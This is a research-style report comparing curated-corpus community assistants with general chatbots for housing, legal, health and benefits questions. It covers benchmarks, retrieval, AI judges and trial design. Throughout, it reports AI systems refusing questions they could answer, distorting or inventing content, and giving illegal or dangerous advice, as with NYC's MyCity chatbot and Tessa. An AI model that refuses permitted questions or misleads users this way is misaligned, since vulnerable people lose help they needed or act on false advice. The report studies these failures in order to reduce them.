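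Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a harmful or false statement. If $m_j$ is 1 when the criterion applies to the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the score for a case is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose the good points in a case add up to 20, and an answer earns 12 of them but also recommends antibiotics for a virus, at a cost of 8. It scores 4 out of 20, or 20%. That makes the test harsher than one that only counts omissions, and it partly explains why the best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, reached only 39.2%. GPT-5.2 is also several generations old by now.

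Of the 38 models, 84% did worse on cases posted after their training ended. When the researchers gave the models relevant medical material to read, much of the loss disappeared. This supports using retrieval, though a general-purpose assistant with good web search could presumably get the same benefit.

Between 35% and 48% of the failures happened because the model didn't fit its medical knowledge to the particular patient. For example, it might recommend the standard drug to someone whose kidney disease rules it out. A clinic can put every guideline it trusts into the assistant's corpus and still have this problem. Writing instructions that make the assistant ask about other conditions and medicines first may help more.

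### Top scores and everyday chatbots

The models that score best on the SNAP test are much slower than the chatbots people use on their phones, so their scores don't reflect the answers most people get. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per question and cost $3.95, not counting the simulated client's turns. Fable 5.1 took 48 minutes and cost $7.48. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which took under three and a half minutes, scored 65.3%.

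NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announced in November that Vals AI had found the same gap in a test of financial advice. The models coached simulated clients through 256 household problems, such as a debt collector's notice. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 76.2%. According to Vals AI, the default models in ChatGPT and in Google's free products came 25th to 28th out of 28, between 11 and 19 points behind. To judge whether its assistant is worth running, a community organization should compare it with those defaults as well as with the leader.

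Good models are not necessarily expensive, however. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, came fifth in the financial test at 1.3 cents per scenario. On the SNAP test it scored 68.9% for 8 cents a question, although it took 37 minutes. A tenants' group that rented such a model could have a better one than the free chatbot its members now use, even without adding any documents. Members would then get more accurate answers, but the improvement would come from the model rather than the curated corpus.

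About 95% of the failures in the financial test were cases where the model left out advice or gave only part of it, so most of the danger to clients came from missing information. An organization can reduce this danger by using its assistant's instructions to list what people tend to overlook.

### Two studies of doctors' tools

The most direct comparisons of specialized and general assistants involve tools for doctors, and their results conflict. Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, while Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence did better.

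Vishwanath's team at NYU Langone, a medical center in New York, posted the first version of its study in December 2025. That version used 1,000 items from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 with newer models and an additional test. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, explains that peer reviewers worried the general models might have trained on the benchmark answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real ones from physicians.

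| | Vishwanath and colleagues, published version | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | MedQA and HealthBench, plus 100 real questions from an institution's ChatGPT | 620 real questions from OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search |
| Graders | Three AI models for the benchmarks; 12 physicians for the real questions | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched to the question's specialty |
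| Scoring of real questions | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| Ahead | The general models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues report results as a *win difference*. If graders prefer a tool in $W$ comparisons and its rival in $L$, out of $N$ in total, the win difference is

$$\frac{W-L}{N}$$

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points on accuracy (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8). Claude and Gemini were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at minus 21.1. These figures come from physicians comparing answers, and don't measure how many more questions an assistant answered correctly. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time. They saw no difference in the remaining 40.3%, where both answers could have been right or both wrong.

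### Why the results differ

Vishwanath's team took its real questions from doctors using ChatGPT, while Feng's team took them from doctors using OpenEvidence. Doctors may choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model. Each study may therefore have favored the tool whose users supplied the questions.

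That can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench. On those questions, OpenEvidence still led in Feng's study, though its accuracy lead was smaller, at 14.1 points, while the general models led in Vishwanath's.

Vishwanath's team relied on AI graders for those questions, and such graders might favor answers that resemble their own. Feng and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and the AI graders' rankings often differed from the physicians'. But the AI graders generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so AI grading alone probably didn't reverse the result either.

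The scoring method may matter more. Graders who follow a rubric look for points listed in advance, while specialists who compare two answers side by side can reward anything that seems useful, including length. In Feng's study, every tool came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. The tools also changed between the two studies, so OpenEvidence may have improved.

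Both studies also face questions about their independence. OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract Vishwanath's study, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had been refused. Eric Oermann, who led the NYU work, said the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Feng's study, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, agreed the plan with it beforehand, and hid the tools' names from the graders and the statistician. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so people outside the company can check the analysis more easily than the recruitment.

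The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and the 149 (1.2%) who completed the survey may differ from those who didn't. About half had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or preferred its style even without its name attached. Its lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, though it didn't disappear. The physicians spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, which leaves little time to look up a doubtful claim.

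Feng's study uses more real questions and better-matched graders, so it is somewhat better evidence of what specialists prefer. Neither study is a safe basis for choosing between the two kinds of assistant, because changing the questions and the scoring method may be enough to change which kind scores higher.

### From doctors' tools to community tools

Even if the two studies agreed, they would be weak evidence about an assistant built by a tenants' group or a refugee service. Neither held the base model constant, so a difference in accuracy could come from the model, the medical literature behind it, or years of engineering. OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day from US physicians and can use them to tune its product, while a volunteer building an assistant from housing leaflets has neither that traffic nor a team of engineers.

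The users differ even more. A cardiologist who asks about a drug interaction knows which facts to include and may notice a strange answer, but someone who has just received a summons can do neither. Feng's team also excluded follow-up messages and questions not in English, which a refugee service would have to answer regularly. A good answer for the public may also need to use plain language and name a local office, which the physicians had no reason to reward.

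A chatbot for Long COVID is closer in scale to what a community organization might build. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which a team at the University of Texas at Austin built for clinicians. For every question, the software consults a curated set of eight expert documents, split into 395 chunks. By default it also searches the medical database PubMed, a register of 887 clinical trials, and 74 published trials from continually updated reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the answer.

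The team tested the chatbot against OpenEvidence on 50 questions chosen by six experts. GPT-4o, now a very old model, graded the answers, giving the chatbot an average of 4.31 out of 5 and OpenEvidence 4.27. The scores varied enough that chance could easily explain the 0.04 gap. More interestingly, three of OpenEvidence's 50 answers received the lowest possible score on at least one measure, while none of the chatbot's did. That might mean the expert documents prevent the worst answers, but three cases are too few to be confident.

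Both tools are specialized, so the comparison can't show whether either beats a general-purpose assistant. But Wu and colleagues cite an earlier Long COVID study in which a curated set of guidance and reviews produced more appropriate answers than a search of PubMed alone. That is evidence that curation itself helps, at least for a disease where many early findings are unreliable. The team now has six Long COVID experts reviewing answers from its chatbot, OpenEvidence and leading general models. The result will be useful, although the users are still clinicians.

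Tests of community-run tools have so far had narrower aims. People's Law School used its 42 questions to compare versions of Beagle+ with one another, and Signpost measured its drafts against its own quality standards. The results can guide the people who run the tools, but they don't show how a general-purpose assistant would have answered the same questions.

Code for America (2026), a civic technology non-profit, is working with Anthropic on Claude-based tools for SNAP caseworkers, which may allow another comparison. Researchers could give the same questions to one of those tools and to ordinary Claude with web search. Both would use the same base model, though caseworkers aren't representative of the public.

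### A trial that would settle it

Suppose a legal aid office in California wants to know whether its housing assistant is better than a general-purpose one. It would first freeze the corpus, then collect new questions from its own phone line, a court's self-help center and people who normally ask ChatGPT, to avoid favoring one tool's users. Staff would remove names and addresses but wouldn't correct spelling or fill in missing facts, and they would keep questions that the corpus can't answer.

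The office would put every question to the free version of ChatGPT, because many tenants would use that otherwise. It would also test four versions of a single base model:

| | Generic instructions | The office's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Open web** | An ordinary general-purpose assistant | The same assistant with the office's advice on what to ask |
| **Curated corpus** | A search tool for the office's documents | The full narrow assistant |

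Comparing the rows shows what the documents add, and comparing the columns shows what the instructions add. The second comparison could weaken the case for curated corpora. If most of the improvement comes from instructing the assistant to ask which paper the tenant has, as the SNAP results may suggest, the office could publish its instructions for anyone to paste into ChatGPT and stop maintaining a chatbot.

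When a question depends on a missing fact, someone who knows the tenant's real situation but hasn't seen the grading criteria should answer the assistant's follow-up questions. Housing lawyers should write down what a safe answer must contain before they see any answers, and other lawyers should grade the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. The graders should count false statements, omissions and refusals separately, because a single accuracy score hides the main trade-off between the two kinds of assistant.

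Imagine 100 questions, of which the corpus covers 70. The narrow assistant answers those 70, gets 63 right and 7 wrong, and refuses the other 30. The general-purpose assistant answers all 100 and gets 75 right and 25 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer does harm $h$, their totals are

$$\text{narrow}=63-7h \qquad \text{general}=75-25h$$

The narrow assistant is better whenever $h$ is greater than two-thirds. A wrong answer about a court deadline surely does more harm than that. A wrong answer about which form to bring to a meeting may not, and the general-purpose assistant would then be the better choice even though it makes more mistakes. A refusal that includes the right phone number is worth more than 0, which further helps the narrow assistant.

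The office would also need enough questions. If both assistants answer the same ones, $d$ is the share on which only one of them is right, and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy to detect, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If one assistant is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the office needs about 150 questions to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy and about 620 to detect a difference of 5. With 42 questions, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more.

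A second stage would involve real tenants, because the Oxford-led study of medical questions showed that good answers don't always lead to good decisions. The office could randomly assign visitors on its website to the narrow assistant or a general-purpose one, with its phone number on both pages. With their permission, it could then check whether those who had received a summons responded to the court in time. If about half normally do, the trial would need roughly 1,560 tenants in each group to detect an improvement of 5 percentage points. That is too many for one tenants' group, but several legal aid offices could manage it together, and comparing their results would also show how much the outcome depends on who runs the assistant.

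The trial should last long enough to include a change in the law, like the one that doubled California's eviction deadline in January 2025. The office would unfreeze the corpus for this stage and maintain it as usual. A narrow assistant is probably most accurate just after its builders finish checking the documents, but tenants will still be using it a year later.

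## How assistants that answer from a curated corpus fail

A narrow assistant can fail even when its builders have just checked its documents, because any of the several steps between question and answer can go wrong. The person who asked usually can't tell which step failed, but staff often can by comparing the question, the retrieved passages and the answer.

| What goes wrong | How staff can recognise it |
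|---|---|
| The corpus lacks the answer | Staff can't find the answer in the documents either |
| The search misses the passage | The documents contain the answer, but the software retrieved other passages |
| The model adds to the passage or distorts it | The software retrieved the right passage, but the answer doesn't match it |
| The user leaves out a decisive fact | The answer would be right for somebody in a different situation |
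| The assistant refuses or answers when it shouldn't | It declines a question its documents cover, or handles a case that needed a person |

A tenants' group needs a log of the retrieved passages to tell whether the assistant missed the relevant passage or distorted it, so the group should ask its contractor for one at the start. Out-of-date documents also cause errors, but preventing those is a matter of maintaining the corpus.

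### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the fall of 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its own business web pages. The chatbot was narrow and had official sources, but a city agency and its contractors ran it, not a community.

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that New York City's AI chatbot was telling people to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024), the chatbot said that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional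 advice, but the chatbot told a reporter who asked that it could be used for professional business advice.

Nobody outside the city could tell which step had failed, and each possible fault needs a different fix. The rule about cash might have been missing from the 2,000 pages, the search might not have found it, or the model might have misread the right page.

The city extended the chatbot to general government services in March 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025), published that December, describes a city review of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of them. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. It also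 had nothing useful for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it gave a detailed answer once the auditors put the words in a more usual order. The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

City officials replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the city had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, not the number of questions people had asked. Using all the questions, they got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) gave it a thumbs down, while the city put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. Both figures seem to describe the same complaints, since 50 is 2.3% of the roughly 2,200 questions people asked. Neither is a good estimate of how many people got a bad answer, because people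 who rate a chatbot are unusual and the rest weren't necessarily satisfied.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by February 4. The city still uses AI elsewhere. A new office to assess the city's algorithms was due by June, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

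### Legal research tools since 2024

Professional tools with much larger budgets have had similar problems. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid made-up answers. The team preregistered 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

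| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI is the closest of the three to a community tool with a curated corpus. It searched only practice guides that more than 650 lawyers had written or selected, while the others searched cases and statutes. The smaller corpus explains why it so often had no answer, but the lawyers' curation did not make the answers it did give more trustworthy. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

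The team also looked for the causes of hallucinations by comparing the answers with the retrieved documents. One answer could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers.

These results are dated, because the tools are from the GPT-4 era and the version of GPT-4 they were compared with had no web search. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the legal research test that included ChatGPT, the specialist products were accurate about 80% of the time when they answered. But it tested different products, so it doesn't show how much Lexis+ AI or Westlaw improved.

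After the 2024 study, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its internal tests had found an error rate of 10% rather than the study's 33%. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that the company and the study may have used different kinds of questions, but the company hasn't revealed enough about its tests for anyone to check. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) reports more than 1,700 legal cases involving hallucinated facts, cases or laws, but that number isn't an error rate because it depends on how many people use AI and how often somebody notices the errors.

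### The corpus lacks the answer

If a tenant asks about eviction from a mobile-home park and the group's corpus covers only apartments, the search still returns several good passages about apartment notices, and the model may adapt them to answer the question.

Models tend to answer even when they don't have enough evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models did this by writing something plausible that the evidence didn't support. *MARO* (2026), which tests assistants on Korean policy reports, cites a finding that adding search can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. This may be because related passages look like evidence.

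The long-term remedy is to add the missing document, so staff need to know which questions went unanswered. A tenants' group could read those questions every week and write a page on the most common one. The corpus will never cover everything, and for rare or complicated subjects it is better to store the phone number of somebody who can help.

### The search misses the passage

Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) measured the search step in detail in *Healthier LLMs*, using PubHealthBench, a set of 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from 687 UK government documents on public health. The documents cover ten topics, and the researchers split them at their headings into 5,358 chunks. Each question came from a single chunk, so the researchers knew which one the search should find.

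They compared eight embedding models with two keyword methods, then merged the rankings with a formula called weighted reciprocal rank fusion:

$$R(d)=\alpha\,\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{dense}}(d)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{sparse}}(d)}$$

Here $r_{\text{dense}}(d)$ is the position of chunk $d$ in the embedding results, $r_{\text{sparse}}(d)$ is its position in the keyword results, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the embedding results. The formula uses only the positions, not the original scores, which are on different scales.

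Suppose a tenant asks which form to file after receiving a summons. Chunk A, a general page about eviction cases, comes 1st in the embedding results and 20th in the keyword results. Chunk B, which names the form, comes 3rd and 2nd. With equal weights, the scores are:

$$R(A)=\frac{0.5}{61}+\frac{0.5}{80}\approx 0.0144 \qquad R(B)=\frac{0.5}{63}+\frac{0.5}{62}\approx 0.0160$$

Chunk B wins because it ranked high in both lists. Adding 60 to each rank keeps a first place from counting too much, since 1/61 is only slightly more than 1/63. If the group raised $\alpha$ to 0.9, chunk A would narrowly win. The best weight in the study varied from 0.50 to 0.80, depending on the embedding model.

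The table shows how often the right chunk was the first result, in the first five results (recall at 5) and in the first ten (recall at 10).

| Search method | First | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only (BM25) | 65% | 87% | 91% |
| NV-Embed-v2 only | 76% | 96% | 98% |
| NV-Embed-v2 with keywords | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| ModernBERT-base only | 63% | 90% | 95% |
| ModernBERT-base with keywords | 74% | 94% | 98% |
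| EmbeddingGemma only | 27% | 55% | 69% |
| EmbeddingGemma with keywords | 63% | 88% | 93% |

Every embedding model did better when combined with keyword search. With keyword search, ModernBERT-base came close to NV-Embed-v2 despite being about 50 times smaller, which helps organizations with small budgets. EmbeddingGemma did so badly alone that combining it with keyword search was hardly better than keyword search by itself. A group that picked EmbeddingGemma without testing it could easily blame the language model for the resulting bad answers.

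Ranking got much worse when the chunk containing the answer was longer than 700 or 800 words, probably because a long chunk mixes several topics. Splitting long pages where the topic changes may therefore help more than using a larger model.

Real users will probably get worse results than these. A model wrote the questions from the guidance, so they are likely to share its vocabulary, and tenants don't use the wording of court websites. The researchers also chose the best weight for each model using the same questions on which they reported the results. A tenants' group should test its search on real messages, after a staff member has marked which chunk answers each one.

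In law, the text most similar to a question may not be the text that applies. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) notes that retrieval remains hard when an answer depends on facts, exceptions and which rule takes precedence. A small housing corpus can avoid some of these errors if staff label each chunk with the place and kind of tenancy it covers, and the software filters by those labels before it searches.

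### The model adds to the passage or distorts it

Given the retrieved chunks, most of the 11 language models in Feldman's study did very well on the multiple-choice questions. MedGemma-27B got 99.2% right, and Gemma-3-27B and Phi-4-14B both got 98.9%. Llama-3.3-70B got 99.5%, but it had written the questions. The older GPT-4.5 had scored 92.5% without any documents, and people allowed a quick web search had scored 88%. Only the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, did badly, at 66.4%.

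Multiple choice makes the task easier than answering a tenant's question, which doesn't come with four options. Models still did well when they received only one chunk, although it was the right chunk for at most 80% of the questions. For the rest, the chunk may have contained enough to rule out the wrong options, or it may have answered the question even though the researchers had marked a different chunk as the right one.

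The researchers therefore had the models answer 760 of the questions in their own words, using up to 15 chunks. Another AI model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers. The medium and large models typically passed its tests of completeness and clarity 88% to 97% of the time. The best model passed its test of faithfulness 64% of the time.

That test was strict because the judge was given only the chunk the question came from and failed any answer that contained advice or information from elsewhere. If someone asked how long a child with chickenpox should stay off school, an answer that added correct advice for pregnant women from another official page would fail. The best model's 36% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were false. Additions can still do harm, though, since a parent may follow advice meant for somebody else. Faithfulness fell sharply when the right chunk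 was further down the list, so better ranking and fewer chunks should both help.

Outright distortion is more serious. In one of Magesh's examples, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern US states. The article it cited said that federal law barred them from having guns, but also that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had struck that law down, which the tool left out. The link worked and a lawyer had written the article, so a hurried reader would have had no reason to suspect the answer.

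Long answers give a model more chances to go wrong. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, broke the answers of eight systems into separate claims. On questions about the EU's data protection law, GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate, and only 1.5% of its claims lacked support. But its answers contained about 18 claims each, and 20.1% of them included at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent, the expected share would be similar:

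$$1-(1-0.015)^{18}\approx 24\%$$

An answer with five claims would have about a 7% chance of containing an unsupported one. A housing assistant can keep its answers short and quote the sentence with the deadline word for word. The study's models are older than those a group could rent today. Its figures for claims that the evidence contradicts are hard to interpret because, for some systems, they are higher than the figures for all unsupported claims, which are supposed to include contradicted ones.

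### How far to trust an AI judge

A small organization can't have lawyers read thousands of answers, so it will be tempted to use an AI judge. Feldman's team checked its own judge against two human experts, who each graded the same 100 answers. The team reported agreement as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time, but their kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

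| Test | Two experts | Judge and expert 1 | Judge and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge agreed with the experts about faithfulness as well as the experts agreed with each other. It did little better than chance at assessing factual consistency, which is whether the parts of the answer that relate to the guidance are accurate and keep its meaning. The experts also found this difficult. The judge's poor result matters because a wrong deadline is a failure of factual consistency.

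Judges may also miss what an answer leaves out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to identify medical answers that clinicians considered incomplete. The judges' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing would give 0.5. Even with the judges' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

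The judge in Feldman's study probably did better on completeness because it had the official passage and a reference answer to compare with. A tenants' group could provide the same help by having a housing lawyer list what each test answer must include. An AI judge could then look for missing items, while a person checks the dates and deadlines.

### The user leaves out a decisive fact

An assistant can retrieve the right passage, repeat it accurately and still mislead a tenant who didn't say which eviction paper they received. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often use everyday terms and repeat popular misconceptions about the law, and that the most likely bad outcome is that the model answers as if those misconceptions were true.

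The evidence on how often assistants fail on questions with a false premise is mixed. Magesh's team found in 2024 that the tools they tested were most accurate on these questions, but they used only 22 of them, and some concerned matters that only lawyers would ask about. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions that legal experts had written by hand. They also found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's or a civil officer's. If that holds for real users, an assistant that does well when its builders test it may do worse for the public.

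To fix this, the assistant has to ask for the missing fact, or at least begin by stating whom the answer applies to. Adding more documents won't help. A tenant with a three-day notice has a chance to notice the mismatch if the answer begins "If a court has sent you a Summons, you have 10 court days," but not if it starts with "you have 10 court days."

### Refusing and answering at the wrong time

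A refusal is useful only when the assistant can't help. When people asked MyCity's chatbot about trash collection and cash assistance, both New York City government topics, it told them its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, declined about a quarter of the questions even though it had enough information to answer them.

Training a model to refuse more can make this worse. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to decline unless the retrieved documents contain the answer. It answered 22.7% of the questions correctly, down from 49.1% without that training. Of the 395 answerable questions it declined, the version without that training had answered 43.2% correctly. But the test also gave credit for answers from a model's own knowledge. A tenants' group may be happy to lose some of those answers,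 since nobody there has checked them.

A larger base model won't necessarily be better at refusing unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that was trained to refuse such questions and explain what was missing. It matched or beat much larger models that hadn't had this training.

*MARO* cites research on "partial abstention", in which a model declines to answer and then answers anyway. In Vals AI's legal research test, ChatGPT sometimes said it couldn't find a particular judgment or law and then answered from its own knowledge, which earned it partial credit. A lawyer can treat such an answer as a lead, but a tenant who reads "I couldn't find the rule for your case, but it's usually five days" will probably remember only the five days.

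*PassiveQA* (2026) describes a better way to refuse. Before the model writes anything, the software checks whether the question is too vague, the documents cover the topic but not this question, or the necessary facts are missing. The refusal includes the reason, so a tenant can add detail if the question was vague, or stop rephrasing and call somebody if the documents don't cover the problem.

An assistant can also fail by answering when a person should take over. The documents may explain illegal lockouts well, but a tenant locked out at night with two children needs someone to phone the landlord. The retrieval score doesn't show this need because it measures only how well the passages match the question. Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, gave some users dieting tips that were dangerous for them. Builders need separate rules for danger and close deadlines, and the assistant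 should apply them before it searches.

Tests should mix questions the assistant ought to answer with ones it ought to decline or refer elsewhere, because an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only the second kind.

### How the failures add up

Suppose the corpus covers 85% of the questions that tenants ask. The search finds the right passage for 96% of those, and the model answers faithfully for 90% of the ones where it has the passage. The share of questions that get a good answer is

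$$0.85\times 0.96\times 0.90\approx 0.73$$

Of every 1,000 questions, 150 have no answer in the corpus, the search fails on another 34, and the model fails to answer another 82 correctly. Together, these failures affect more than a quarter of the questions, though each rate looks respectable alone.

PubHealthBench can't be used to estimate what share of people's questions a corpus covers. All its questions came from the guidance, so the corpus covers 100% of them by design. A group that writes test questions from its own leaflets will have the same problem. To estimate coverage, it needs questions from tenants who haven't seen the documents.

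The table shows what happens if the group halves one kind of failure at a time, or only teaches the assistant to refuse. Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple: the assistant answers every question unless it has been taught to refuse, and any answer without the right passage is wrong.

| Change | Good answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 734 | 266 | 0 |
| Halve the gaps in the corpus | 799 | 201 | 0 |
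| Halve the missed searches | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Halve the unfaithful answers | 775 | 225 | 0 |
| Refuse 90% of questions without the right passage | 734 | 100 | 166 |

Filling gaps in the corpus adds the most good answers here, because coverage is the weakest of the three steps. Better search helps least. If coverage were 98% and faithfulness 80%, the group should work on the model's instructions first.

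Refusing prevents 166 wrong answers but adds no good ones, so those 166 tenants still need someone to call. The assistant here gives 100 wrong answers, whereas one that never refused would give 136 even if its corpus had no gaps.

If the assistant were more cautious and also refused a random tenth of the questions for which it had the right passage, it would avoid about 8 more wrong answers but lose 73 good ones. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a good answer does good, which may be true of court deadlines but not of most questions.

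The calculation also assumes that tenants provide every fact that matters. If one in ten leaves out a decisive one and the assistant doesn't ask, the 734 good answers fall to 661. Instructing the assistant to ask which paper the tenant is holding could recover many of the 73 lost answers, with far less work than writing the pages needed to halve the gaps in the corpus.

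## Whether community design produces a better cultural fit

A tenant may close the chat even if the assistant gives the right deadline and asks which document they have, perhaps because it asked for their immigration status in the second message or sent them to an office that no bus reaches. Supporters of community design expect people who know the users to prevent such mistakes. "Cultural fit" is too vague to test as a whole, but evaluators can check each of these five parts.

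| Part | A check the tenants' group could run | Who can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Language and dialect | Send one question in formal English, in everyday Spanish and with spelling mistakes | People who speak and write that way |
| Words that don't shame | Ask tenants who are behind on rent how the reply made them feel | Those tenants |
| Examples that match people's lives | Look for advice that assumes a car, savings or a printer | Tenants and front-line staff |
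| Local services | Call every phone number the assistant gives | Anyone with a phone |
| Dangerous disclosures | List each personal detail the assistant asks for, and who could get hold of it | An immigration lawyer, and tenants with reason to be afraid |

A careful outsider could check the phone numbers without the community's help. Participation should matter more for judging whether a reply shames the people who would receive it, because only they can say.

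Translation alone is rarely enough, according to several studies cited in *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (2025), a paper on maternal health chatbots. A narrow subject doesn't guarantee a good cultural fit either. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) mentions a menstrual-health chatbot from India whose developers fine-tuned it entirely on English data.

### Gaps that users found

Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organization, runs Roo, a chatbot for teenagers. Roo looks for keywords in a question and picks a reply from a library that the organization's educators wrote. Teenagers and others opened about 640,000 sessions with it in 2023.

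In a study published in 2026, *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot*, Liem, Casline and colleagues asked 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers aged 15 to 18 to review Roo. The teenagers belonged to a youth council that Northwestern University had recruited online. They tried Roo on their own, then spent a week discussing it on a private Discord server. The researchers posted three open-ended questions, counted emoji reactions as signs of agreement, and let the teenagers check the summaries before Planned Parenthood saw them.

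The teenagers found that Roo had no reply to many "medium-depth" questions. It had no buttons for sexual assault or miscarriage, and it offered very little on transgender health care, such as hormone therapy and chest binding. Some of the teenagers couldn't tell whether they were talking to an AI, a script or a person.

Their comments on shame were more complicated. One teenager thought a reply about when people first have sex undercut its own message that there is no hurry, and might pressure someone to have sex by 17. Another was tired of hearing that "everybody is different" and wanted statistics, and seven others liked that comment. Educators who heard only one of these complaints could easily have made the other problem worse.

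The teenagers also objected to the suggested question "Does it hurt for girls to have sex for the first time?", because it leaves out some of the people it applies to. But one of them pointed out that a young girl will probably ask it in those words, so Roo still has to understand them. Developers therefore need to test what an assistant understands separately from what it says. For example, a housing assistant should recognise "am i a deadbeat if i cant pay" as a question about unpaid rent but not repeat "deadbeat" in its reply.

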